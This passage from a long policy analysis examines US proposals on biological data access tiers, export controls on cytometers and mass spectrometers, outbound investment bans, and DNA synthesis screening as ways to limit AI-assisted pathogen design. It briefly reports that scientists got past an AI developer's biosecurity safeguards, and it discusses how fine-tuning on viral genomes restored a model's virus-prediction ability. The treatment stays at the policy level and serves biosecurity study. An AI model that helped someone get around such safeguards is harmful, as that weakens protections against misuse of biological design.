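Rules on sales don't prevent theft. In recommendation 2.4a, the commission wants Congress to direct the Department of Homeland Security to ensure that "critical infrastructure" includes biotechnology infrastructure and data. The government uses that term for systems, such as power grids and hospitals, whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. Their operators can get threat warnings and cybersecurity help, much of it voluntary.

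This recommendation covers more kinds of data than 4.2a because it is not limited to data about people. A company's records on industrial yeast could qualify, and a collection of virus measurements might too. But the label is meant to protect data that their owners already want to keep safe. It would not prevent a laboratory from publishing its virus measurements for anyone to download, including people in China.

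### How harmless data become sensitive

Because a list of sensitive data can go out of date, the commissioners want Congress to keep reassessing which types of data are sensitive. Their example is data on the microbes in the human gut. People used to think this data was harmless, but after scientists collected and analyzed it on a large scale, they found that a person's gut microbes can carry a unique signature that could identify that person.

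The Justice Department's rule does not fully cover this example. It defines genomic data as the genetic instructions found in a human cell, which excludes bacterial DNA. The three other 'omic categories also describe human molecules. Gut-microbe results might count as personal health data if they revealed something about people's health, but the threshold would then be 10,000 people instead of 100. The department has said it may regulate more kinds of human 'omic data later, so the hearings the commission wants could be useful.

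Most data on viruses and dangerous bacteria are even more clearly outside the rule. A genome sequence from an influenza virus usually reveals nothing about the patient it came from, although closely related virus genomes can sometimes show who infected whom. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* generally excludes data that do not relate to an individual. The Justice Department also excluded pathogen-specific data even when they are part of a human 'omic dataset, agreeing with a commenter that such data serve important public health functions.

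This is sensible if the aim is to protect people's identities. It makes less sense if the aim is to prevent someone from training a model to design a more dangerous virus. Suppose a company has the genomes of 500 Americans, with all names removed, and detailed measurements showing which mutations help a potential pandemic virus escape human antibodies. The rule forbids the company to sell the genomes to a buyer in Shanghai but says nothing against selling it the virus measurements. (Ordinary export controls might.)

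The commission's reasoning about gut microbes could also apply to pathogens. New methods made it possible to identify people from ordinary microbe data, and training AI on ordinary virus data could similarly make that data useful for designing viruses. The commissioners do not make this argument in recommendation 4.2a, and their definition does not allow for it, because a virus dataset can be dangerous without identifying anyone.

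### What models learn from viral data

Other researchers have proposed restricting a narrow class of pathogen data because AI models could learn dangerous abilities from them. More than 100 scientists endorsed data controls against harmful uses of AI at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a detailed plan, based on the claim that a model's training data largely determine which dangerous abilities it acquires.

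Some of the evidence comes from developers who deliberately left out viral data. ESM3 generates protein sequences, and its developers found that excluding viral proteins from its training data noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related tests. Evo 2's developers withheld viral genomes, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

In a later experiment, some of the scientists behind the 2026 plan trained Evo 2 further on genomes of human-infecting viruses, which had been missing from its original training data. The altered model was better than the original at predicting the sequences of virus genomes held back from this extra training. It was also better at predicting which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 would escape the immune system.

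The comparison is fairly direct because the same model was tested before and after the data were added. It supports the view that viral data matter for a model's abilities with viruses. But predicting sequences and variants is still some way short of designing a working virus, and the experiment did not involve making one. The experiment also shows the limits of leaving data out of an open-weight model, since large collections of virus genomes are public and others can train the model on them.

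Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose restricting only newly created data. They are most concerned about functional data, such as measurements of how changing the letters of a virus's genome one at a time affects its ability to enter a cell. They expect such measurements to be especially useful to a model because cells and bodies are too complicated for anyone to predict a virus's behavior reliably from its genome alone.

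They admit that this is an assumption. Several existing models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If future models can learn enough from sequences that are already public, guarding new functional data will achieve much less, and the plan will need revising. The researchers recommend testing the assumption by adding and removing particular types of data and measuring what changes.

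### Five levels of access

The plan sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name resembles the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two systems have no connection. Each level depends on what an AI model could reasonably learn from the data:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None |
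| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or avoid detection | Proof of identity and credentials |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use |
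| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible human pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

The 500 human genomes in the earlier example would be at BDL-0, since the plan is not about privacy. The measurements of antibody escape would be at BDL-3 or BDL-4. The plan and the Justice Department's rule therefore restrict almost entirely different data. The rule targets buyers connected to six countries, while the BDL conditions would apply to an American graduate student as well.

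At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. The data would stay there, as they do in the NIH's All of Us program, and a reviewer would check the results before anything left. Health researchers in England already use such a platform, OpenSAFELY, but nobody has shown that one can support training a large AI model. If scientists trained a model on highly hazardous data in a trusted research environment, the operators would not let them remove the model's weights.

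Some of the proposed safeguards are further from ready. At BDL-3, the researchers call for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from the machine's operators. They write that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout research is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. They suggest marking datasets with hidden identifiers to trace leaks, but these may not survive editing or laboratory work.

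Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A scientist planning to measure mutations in a virus would classify the data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool from the board. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments. The scientist could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to companies and privately funded laboratories as well as to scientists with federal grants. If Congress did not act, agencies such as NIH could begin with rules for the research they fund.

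### The open-science objection

Open data help scientists check one another's work and discover things the people who collected the data did not look for. In virology, openness can also save lives. Chinese scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and developers elsewhere began designing vaccines within days. They would have started later if they had needed to apply for access.

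Scientists also have reason to distrust the people who would decide on access. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that NIH committees can take months to approve requests for human genetic data, that some decisions have seemed arbitrary, and that researchers have little chance to appeal.

They reply that the restrictions would be narrow and the procedures better. Most biological data would remain open, officials would have deadlines, and the board would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. They add that careful rules written now would be better than hasty ones written after a scare. They also argue that controls on data could make it safer to release models openly, because people who downloaded a model would find it harder to get the data needed to make it dangerous.

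That reply is convincing for the top levels, where the data are scarce, expensive to produce and closely related to the feared abilities. It is much less convincing for BDL-1, which could include any new genome from an animal or plant virus. Such genomes are a large part of ordinary virology, and the Evo 2 experiment suggests that public sequences are already enough to restore some of what the developers removed. Restricting new sequences would inconvenience many scientists for a small gain in safety. The exception for outbreaks could also come too late, since the first sequences of a new virus matter most before anyone knows how serious the outbreak will be.

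At every level, American restrictions mainly slow down Americans if laboratories elsewhere publish the same measurements. The researchers accept that the plan can only work in the long run if all the countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules. China would have to adopt them too, so this approach is very different from keeping American data away from China.

### Could the Web of Biological Data carry the levels?

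The commission's plan for the WOBD leaves room for restricting access to some virus data. Measurements of how a virus spreads or escapes immunity would fit among the functional data that the commissioners want managers to treat with special care. The national laboratory in charge would need to build controlled access for health records anyway, and it could use many of the same controls for virus data.

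The rules for using that system would be harder to settle. The commission would have the WOBD's managers make most access decisions case by case, but Bloomfield and colleagues want objective categories that treat similar datasets alike. They also want a neutral regulator that does not fund the scientists it regulates, but the Department of Energy, which would run the WOBD, funds a lot of biological research. Privately funded laboratories could stay out of the WOBD or publish their data elsewhere.

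The BDL plan requires a decision about access before collection begins. This fits the commission's one-year deadline only if access for approved users counts as meeting it. The managers would still need a reason to treat a virus dataset as sensitive, and the commission's definition would not give them one because it depends on identifying people.

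## What export controls did the commission recommend?

In recommendation 3.3b, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology says Congress should direct the Department of Commerce to "consider" blocking sales to China of specific, highly sophisticated American biotechnology items that would pose a substantial risk to national security if used for military purposes. Export controls can restrict sales of American instruments, which a laboratory in China could use to collect its own data even if no American data reached the country.

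Congress would be asking Commerce only to consider such controls, so the department could decide against them and still comply. The commission names no particular items and sets no deadline, but it does specify that the controls would be country-wide. They would apply to every buyer in China, civilian or military.

The Commerce Department already had authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose export controls without new legislation. In January 2025, it used that authority to issue a rule restricting exports of two kinds of laboratory instrument. The commission published its final report three months later, but recommendation 3.3b does not mention that rule.

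### When export controls work

The United States and its allies mostly align their biotechnology controls through the Australia Group, a 42-country association that monitors trade in goods related to chemical and biological weapons. In December 2024, for example, the Commerce Department adopted decisions from the group's 2023 and 2024 meetings. The changes included new controls on automated peptide synthesizers, which build short chains of amino acids, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chem-Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024).

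The commissioners think export controls work best at a chokepoint, where buyers need a product that only a few companies and countries can make. The suppliers also have to agree not to sell it, or the buyer will go to one that still sells it. The control must also delay the buyer long enough to be useful. A five-year delay may let the United States get ahead, but a six-month delay may do little except lose an American company a customer.

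The present system relies heavily on judging each buyer and stated use. The commissioners object that buyers can hide what an item is for or pass it on later. They also point to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which blurs the line between commercial and military research. Burnham and Yang write in FDD's *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), a think-tank brief that supports the January rule, that the People's Liberation Army has extensive ties to civilian companies such as BGI and MGI Tech. If they are right, even an honest promise of civilian use gives little assurance that an item won't reach the military.

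A case from the chip industry shows how checks on buyers can fail. Cadence Design Systems, an American company, sold chip-design software and hardware to Central South CAD Center, an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the US government's list of restricted buyers. In 2025, Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Commerce Department alleged that Cadence had reason to know who the customer was, so this was partly a failure to check properly.

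The commission's main model for a different approach is the set of chip controls Commerce introduced in October 2022. Many of them were country-wide, and a year later Commerce extended them to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated. Chips meet the commission's tests unusually well because making advanced ones takes extremely specialized equipment, which only a few allied countries produce and which China would find very hard to make.

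Biotechnology is much less suited to export controls than chips are, as the commissioners acknowledge. Much of its value is in skilled people, data, intellectual property and industrial processes, which are hard to stop at a border. Equipment is easier to control, but the commissioners expect that controlling it would cause a shorter delay than the chip controls did. A laboratory without the best instrument can often get some of the same information from an older one with more work, while a chip factory has far fewer ways to work around missing equipment.

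### The commission's conditions

The commissioners still want Commerce to be more aggressive with biotechnology, provided that it is also quicker to change course. Their conditions for a good control are that:

- it covers specific items;
- it can give the United States and its main partners enough time to secure an advantage;
- the government combines it with support for American companies, especially small and medium ones, so that they survive the loss of sales;
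- the government removes it once it stops helping;
- allies adopt it too, so that the equipment is off limits to China from every major supplier.

For the third condition, the commissioners suggest their proposed Independence Investment Fund, which would put money into American technology companies.

The fourth condition, that someone notices when a control has stopped working, may be the hardest to meet. The commission proposes no review date or measure of success. It relies on companies to tell the government, in good faith, where the leading edge of the technology is. Companies would know best, but one that has lost its Chinese customers has a reason to say that foreign competitors have caught up.

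Existing government procedure also makes some export restrictions hard to lift. Five departments, including Commerce and Defense, decide which organizations go on the Entity List, the main list of restricted foreign buyers. They can add a name by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one, according to an Entity List notice from January 2025. That procedure applies to buyers rather than equipment, but a similar one for equipment would make the commission's condition very difficult to satisfy.

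### The January 2025 rule on laboratory instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its rule on laboratory instruments in the last days of the Biden administration. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (BIS, 2025) took effect on 16 January 2025 and covers two kinds of machine.

*Flow cytometers and cell sorters.* Flow cytometers, the machines in NIST's benchmark study, measure light from fluorescent dyes that scientists use to mark particular molecules in cells. Machines with more detectors can measure more features of the same cell. The rule covers machines with at least 26 detectors or channels. It also covers those specially designed for spectral analysis, which record the full range of colors from each cell, so they can separate dyes that look alike.

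Liquid chromatography mass spectrometers separate a mixture in a liquid and then weigh the molecules in it. The rule covers only those specially designed for "top-down" study of proteins. Most laboratories cut proteins into pieces before weighing them, but top-down studies involve weighing proteins whole, so researchers can see which chemical changes occur together on a single molecule.

BIS also restricted the technology for developing or producing these machines. It excluded instruments that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared as medical devices.

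BIS's reasoning was largely about AI. It wrote that the instruments produce detailed data that help people develop biological design tools. A cytometer, for example, can measure 30 features on each of a million cells in one experiment. BIS feared that some countries would use such data to train AI systems for enhancing human performance, connecting brains to machines, making new materials, and "possibly biological weapons".

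This argument holds only if the instrument produces better data than the buyer could get otherwise, the data make a model noticeably better, and the model helps an army. The first condition is plausible for these machines. In *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (BIS, 2025), the bureau said there was evidence that certain countries were pursuing military advantage from such techniques, but it did not describe the evidence. The rule restricts the machines and the knowledge of how to make them, but not the data they produce or the weights of a model trained on those data.

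How BIS treats a sale depends on where the instrument is going:

| Destination | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Countries in Group A:1, mostly US allies | No license needed |
| Most other countries | License needed unless an exception applies; BIS judges each application individually |
| China, Russia and other countries that are under a US arms embargo and also on a list of national security concerns; Macau; countries in Group E, such as Syria | License needed; BIS presumes that it will refuse |

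The rule refers to groups of countries, so its effect changes when the membership of those groups changes. Cambodia was in the strictest category until February 2026, when BIS removed it from the list of countries under an arms embargo. Applications to export these instruments to Cambodia should now get an individual review.

BIS issued the rule in interim form, so it applied immediately, and the public could comment until 17 March 2025. BIS sent a final version to the White House for review that September, and reviewers approved it on 11 December, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025). The final version's title mentions software as well as equipment and technology, so BIS may have widened the rule. The blog's author expected publication within a week, but Miller & Chevalier's review, which runs to the end of June 2026, lists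 the January 2025 rule and no final version. The interim rule can remain in force without one.

### One sale to Guangzhou

Suppose a hospital in Guangzhou orders a spectral flow cytometer with 30 detectors from an American manufacturer. The hospital wants to study leukemia.

Before January 2025, the cytometer came under a general entry for laboratory equipment, which required a license only for exports to Iraq, Pakistan and North Korea. The manufacturer would have checked whether the hospital was on the Entity List and looked for signs that the hospital planned to use the machine for military work. If the manufacturer found neither, it could have shipped the machine without asking the government. If military researchers later borrowed the cytometer, American officials might never have found out.

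Now the manufacturer has to apply for a license even though the hospital isn't on any list, and BIS refuses by default. The manufacturer can try to change the officials' minds, but a good reputation and a worthy project would probably not be enough. The officials no longer have to predict what the hospital will do with the machine, but they will sometimes block research that would have harmed nobody.

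Changing the instrument or the destination could change the result. A cytometer with 20 detectors and no spectral design would still come under the old entry. The manufacturer could sell the 30-detector model to a laboratory in Japan without a license, but the laboratory would need one to send it on to Guangzhou.

The hospital could instead send its samples to a laboratory abroad that owns such a machine and receive the measurements by email, if Chinese law allowed it. The Justice Department's data rule would not normally apply, because the samples come from Chinese patients. The instrument rule depends on the destination, not on where the owner is headquartered, so a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List could also buy the cytometer for its own laboratory in Germany.

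Commerce has tried to deal with similar gaps for chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), a November 2026 rule, restricts chip exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The January 2025 rule has no equivalent for laboratories that supply large amounts of biological data.

### How the rule compares with the commission's conditions

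BIS wrote its rule before the commission published its conditions, but the rule fits them in being specific. A manufacturer can tell whether it needs a license by counting detectors, and ordinary cytometers stay on sale. The presumption of refusal also makes the rule country-wide in practice.

It is less clear that the rule gains useful time. BIS does not estimate how long Chinese manufacturers would need to make comparable instruments, or how much worse a model would be without the data. Sony, a Japanese company, also sells spectral cytometers, so the hospital in Guangzhou can buy one from Sony unless Japan restricts them too or the machine contains enough American technology to fall under US rules.

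The rule includes no help for manufacturers. BIS expected it to lead to about 1,170 more license applications a year and roughly 580 hours of extra work, or about half an hour per application. That estimate does not include the value of lost sales.

BIS also gave the rule no end date. The threshold of 26 detectors will probably become outdated as instruments improve, and if Chinese companies learn to make equivalent machines, the rule will mainly protect them from American competition. The commission asked for controls that the government can remove quickly, but BIS would have to decide to reconsider this rule.

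Commerce has not followed the rule with a series of similar controls on biotechnology. Miller & Chevalier describe BIS as relatively inactive from early 2025 to mid-2026, a period of high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. They also report that it processed license applications more slowly. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on some advanced chips. It began reviewing applications individually, instead of presuming it would refuse them, if exporters met certain requirements. The November chip rule was stricter on remote access. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have controlled some model weights but that Commerce never enforced.

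BIS also tried to improve its checks on buyers. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on listed organizations to companies at least half owned by them. Less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China, it paused the change until 10 November 2026. The commission wanted flexible controls, but pausing a rule for a trade deal differs from the flexibility it wanted.

### American money in Chinese biotechnology

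In recommendation 3.3a, the commission says Congress "must" require rules on outbound investment, so that American capital does not support Chinese biotechnology that could threaten national security. An export control does not stop an American investor from funding a Chinese company to develop its own version of a restricted instrument. Investors may also give the company management advice, contacts and access to markets.

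The commissioners acknowledged that the government knew little about American investment in China. Experts told them that about 20 percent of these transactions have no reported value. The commissioners therefore wanted investors to notify the Treasury about relevant biotechnology deals. After a year, the Treasury would report its findings to Congress, which could then decide whether to screen or ban some investments.

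The Treasury already had a program of this kind, begun on 2 January 2025, for semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It received only about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In December 2025 Congress gave the program a basis in law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act's list of five sectors leaves out biotechnology, but the Treasury secretary can add more, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

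On 22 October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed adding biotechnology to the outbound investment rules. His proposal goes well beyond the commission's request because it would ban the investments rather than require notice of them. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) lists the activities that would make investment in a Chinese company illegal. They include engineering or using living things to produce dangerous agents, explosives, advanced materials, drugs or biofuels, and making brain-computer interfaces or some biomanufacturing equipment.

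The same proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which the Treasury calls "super intelligence". Investment in a developer of biological AI models, such as BioMap, could therefore be banned for two reasons.

The public has until 7 December 2026 to comment. The Treasury must issue its regulations by 13 March 2027, and the existing program stays in force until the new rules take effect, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

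Recommendation 2.5c concerns foreign investment in American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews these investments. Some investors must notify the committee in advance if the company works on "critical technologies", a category based largely on Commerce's export control lists. Adding an instrument to those lists can therefore bring more scrutiny of a Chinese investor in the company that makes it. If Commerce leaves an important technology off the lists, the committee may not learn of a deal in time.

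### What allies would have to do

In recommendation 6.2b, the commission asks Congress to require the State Department to write, within a year, a strategy for aligning export controls among allies.

The commissioners blame existing arrangements for much of the problem. *Protect Biotechnology with U.S. Allies and Partners*, another section of the final report, describes how slowly the Wassenaar Arrangement works. This group of countries coordinates controls on conventional weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. Because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member, it has made only minor changes to its control lists in recent years. Meanwhile, buyers can look for the country with the weakest rules.

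BIS got around this in a 2024 rule that introduced controls on quantum computers, chips and aerospace technology. The controls were consistent with those of several partners, but the relevant international group had not yet agreed to them, and the government promised to seek its agreement afterward. Commerce could try the same for biological instruments, starting with the few countries whose companies make the most advanced ones. The January 2025 rule cites no matching controls by allies, though it does restrict what they can do with American machines they have already bought.

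### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to country-wide controls is that American companies lose customers to foreign ones. The commissioners acknowledge this risk, so they want financial support to accompany controls. Alan Estevez, who oversaw BIS when it issued the instrument rule, replied that the bureau had designed the rule to focus on countries of concern while letting the rest of the world use the instruments. That answers the worry about research in other countries, but it does not help a manufacturer with many Chinese customers.

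Critics of the Treasury proposal have focused on its breadth. In Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Goujon and Bouchaud call its bans "uncharacteristically broad" and expect companies to struggle to tell which deals the bans cover. MichBio, a state industry association, raises questions about international partnerships and financing in *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*. China's Commerce Ministry said the plan could strain commercial ties and harm American companies, and reserved the right to respond, according to EconoTimes' *China Opposes U.S. Plan That Would Add Biotech to Investment Controls* (2026).

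Supporters reply that the breadth is intentional. In a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said American companies should not strengthen China's biotechnology industry while laboratories at home sit empty. His argument is mostly about where companies develop and make medicines. That concern is reasonable, and the commission shares it, but it does not show that investing in an ordinary Chinese drug company creates a military risk. The Treasury has made one significant concession to industry. Its proposal would exempt deals in which large drug companies license medicines from Chinese firms, as Liu (2026) reported in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*.

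The bans would also take effect without the year of notifications that the commission wanted. The Treasury may have good reasons for this, but it can't have learned much about biotechnology from the notifications it has received so far, which concerned semiconductors and AI.

China can also impose export controls. In autumn 2026 it proposed restricting exports of its own AI, biopharmaceutical and solar technology, which could limit foreign companies' access, according to China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026). The Chinese government presumably thinks its companies have some biotechnology that foreigners value. American officials looking for chokepoints would have to consider that China may control a few of them.

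## What did it recommend on DNA synthesis screening and biosecurity oversight?

Controls on data and instruments apply before a biological AI model is trained, while gene synthesis screening applies when someone wants to turn a design into a physical molecule. A DNA sequence on a computer does nothing until someone makes it, and many laboratories order their DNA from a company. The company can check the order and the customer's identity before shipping.

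The check works the same way whether the customer used an open-weight model, a chatbot or no AI at all. It therefore still applies when AI developers' own safeguards fail, as they sometimes do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around the biosecurity safeguards on its models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

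The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology addresses screening in recommendation 4.4a, which covers much more than DNA orders. The commission says Congress "must" direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible biotechnology. It suggests a single new body in the Department of Commerce as "one solution", but Congress has not created it. The White House has made screening a condition of federal research money, and a Senate bill would require it of every supplier that sells to American customers.

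### How screening works

The commission's staff described the usual screening process in *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024). A researcher sends a sequence to a gene synthesis company. The company, or a contractor, compares it with a database that includes sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and looks into the customer. If nothing seems wrong, the company makes the DNA and ships it. Otherwise it can refuse the order and may alert the authorities.

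A match does not prove bad intent, since people who develop vaccines and tests also need pieces of dangerous viruses. How concerning a match is can depend on which part of the virus's genome the customer wants and how much of it. Experts disagree about which sequences belong in the databases.

Screening that compares DNA with known sequences can miss novel designs. The staff wrote that fixing this would take better data on what sequences do and faster ways to check new sequences against that data. The commission's proposals for biological data could therefore help security as well as research. But such data could be hazardous if it described how viruses work, so Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict some of it.

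The staff thought screening would work best against accidental orders and unskilled people. They did not expect it to stop a government or a sophisticated group, which could make its own DNA. Screening is still useful against the misuse of AI, because a person who needs a model's help to design something will probably also need a company's help to make it. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, could weaken this protection because no supplier has to see the sequence.

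In 2024, American law did not require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders or report suspicious ones. They could follow guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, but the two differed and both were voluntary. In recent tests, several American companies shipped fragments of regulated viruses without asking the buyer any questions, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a summary of the Senate bill by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

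In June 2024, the commission's staff proposed in *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) that Congress choose an organization to set minimum standards for every supplier based in the United States or shipping there. The organization would run exercises to verify that suppliers met the standards. It would also run voluntary stress tests to find where the standards failed, then revise them.

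The staff also wanted suppliers to report concerns in tiers, with quick and perhaps automatic reports for minor ones. Suppliers were choosing their own thresholds, and many set them so high that they reported very little. As a result, the government had little data for judging whether it was worrying about the right sequences. The paper left open whether a federal agency or a public-private partnership should be in charge, and mentioned the aviation industry's system for sharing safety information as a possible model.

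### What the commissioners thought was wrong

By April 2025, the commissioners had made screening part of a broader complaint about biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse) and biosafety (preventing accidents). They made this complaint in *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the part of the final report containing recommendation 4.4a.

The commissioners regard moratoria as a blunt tool. In the early days of genetic engineering, researchers paused their own work and spent years developing an oversight system with the government. The commissioners compare this with the calls to pause large AI experiments after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The government took about a year to set up its AI Safety Institute, and they say this delay reduced confidence in its ability to oversee AI. They want to avoid such stops and starts in biotechnology, partly because China is advancing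 so quickly.

List-based controls work better for dangers scientists already understand. The main American example is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous organisms and toxins. A list is little help with an organism nobody has studied, and officials often update it too late.

Responsibility for biosecurity is also split among agencies. HHS, the FBI and the White House all have some part in gene synthesis policy, and several offices inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different schedules. Many of the agencies assigned biosecurity consider it secondary to their main work, so they have little reason to do it well.

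The commissioners blame this arrangement for long delays. The government took 13 years to update its screening guidance and 10 years to modernize its oversight of research that could make pathogens more dangerous or be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) similarly describes American screening as a series of reactions by government and industry after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002.

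Fragmentation may not be the only cause of the delays. Officials also had to wait for screening software to improve and for people to agree on what counted as dangerous. The commissioners point out that the government does not routinely evaluate its oversight, so it does not know how much safety it gains or how much innovation it loses. That is a good criticism, but without those evaluations, nobody can show how much better a single body would do.

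### The five tasks of the proposed body

The body would be both a source of help for innovators and an enforcer of rules. The commissioners chose Commerce because it promotes innovation, has a focus on security, and already has experience with standards through NIST. The new body would work with the White House coordination office that the commission proposes elsewhere. It would have five tasks:

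1. *Identify new risks.* Its staff would test laboratory equipment and "advanced tools", which might include AI models, though the commissioners don't say so. It would also set up a no-fault reporting system and a channel for whistleblowers.
2. *Pay for research.* The body would fund ambitious projects on safety and security, including the use of machine learning to judge how worrying a novel sequence or organism is. It could also try out new tools and ways of organizing oversight in a "sandbox", a controlled setting for experiments, with the people who would have to use them.
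3. *Spread good practice.* It would make standards more consistent across the agencies that fund research, and help train biosafety and biosecurity staff.
4. *Consolidate and enforce policy.* The body would immediately begin modernizing and overseeing the Select Agent Program and enforcing gene synthesis screening. Later it would update other policies and license laboratories that work at the two highest biosafety levels. It would also help other agencies where biotechnology overlaps with other fields, for example with cybersecurity policies that involve "biological algorithms and data".
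5. *Work with other countries.* It would share information and technical advances, and try to improve international standards.

AI appears here mainly as a tool for assessing biological risks and as something to protect from hackers. The fourth task is the one that would make screening enforceable, but the commissioners leave out most of the details an enforcer would need. They do not set penalties or say outright that Congress should require screening for privately funded buyers, but they complain that existing frameworks cover only federal research, so they presumably want wider coverage.

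### From a voluntary framework to a condition of funding

The executive branch was already changing its policy when the final report came out. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under President Biden, had released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework stemmed from Biden's 2023 order on AI, and OSTP presented it as a way to manage AI's risks in biology. It would require scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed its rules. Buyers could check for the declaration on a supplier's website, according to *Customers* (2024), a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

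That requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. A notice then appeared on *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, stating that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute explains in the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026) that the order called for enforcement mechanisms and a strategy to extend screening to work without federal funding.

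The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It is much stricter. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) to a screening service that NIST has verified;
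- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and algorithm for identifying dangerous sequences, and test suppliers and screening services by trying to get past their screening. HHS will keep the public list of approved suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

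The penalties fall mostly on recipients of federal money. A violation can end a grant immediately and make the recipient ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. The government can treat one researcher's purchase as a violation by the whole university. It can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

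This policy gives the commission much of what it wanted on screening without creating a new body. Officials will test suppliers instead of relying on their declarations, as the commission's staff recommended in 2024. They will also use common procedures for reporting. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places obligations on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design tools.

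Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found gaps in it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make misuse harder but was vaguely worded in places and covered only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines.

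Money could be an even bigger problem, because NIST's duties depend on available funding and Endy doubted the agency would get enough to finish so much work so quickly. NIST already has a program, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, that works with outside organizations to improve screening standards and looks for ways to reduce the risks of AI design tools. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) passed in July would authorize $5 million a year for such work from 2027 to 2031, but the Senate has not passed it.

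### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

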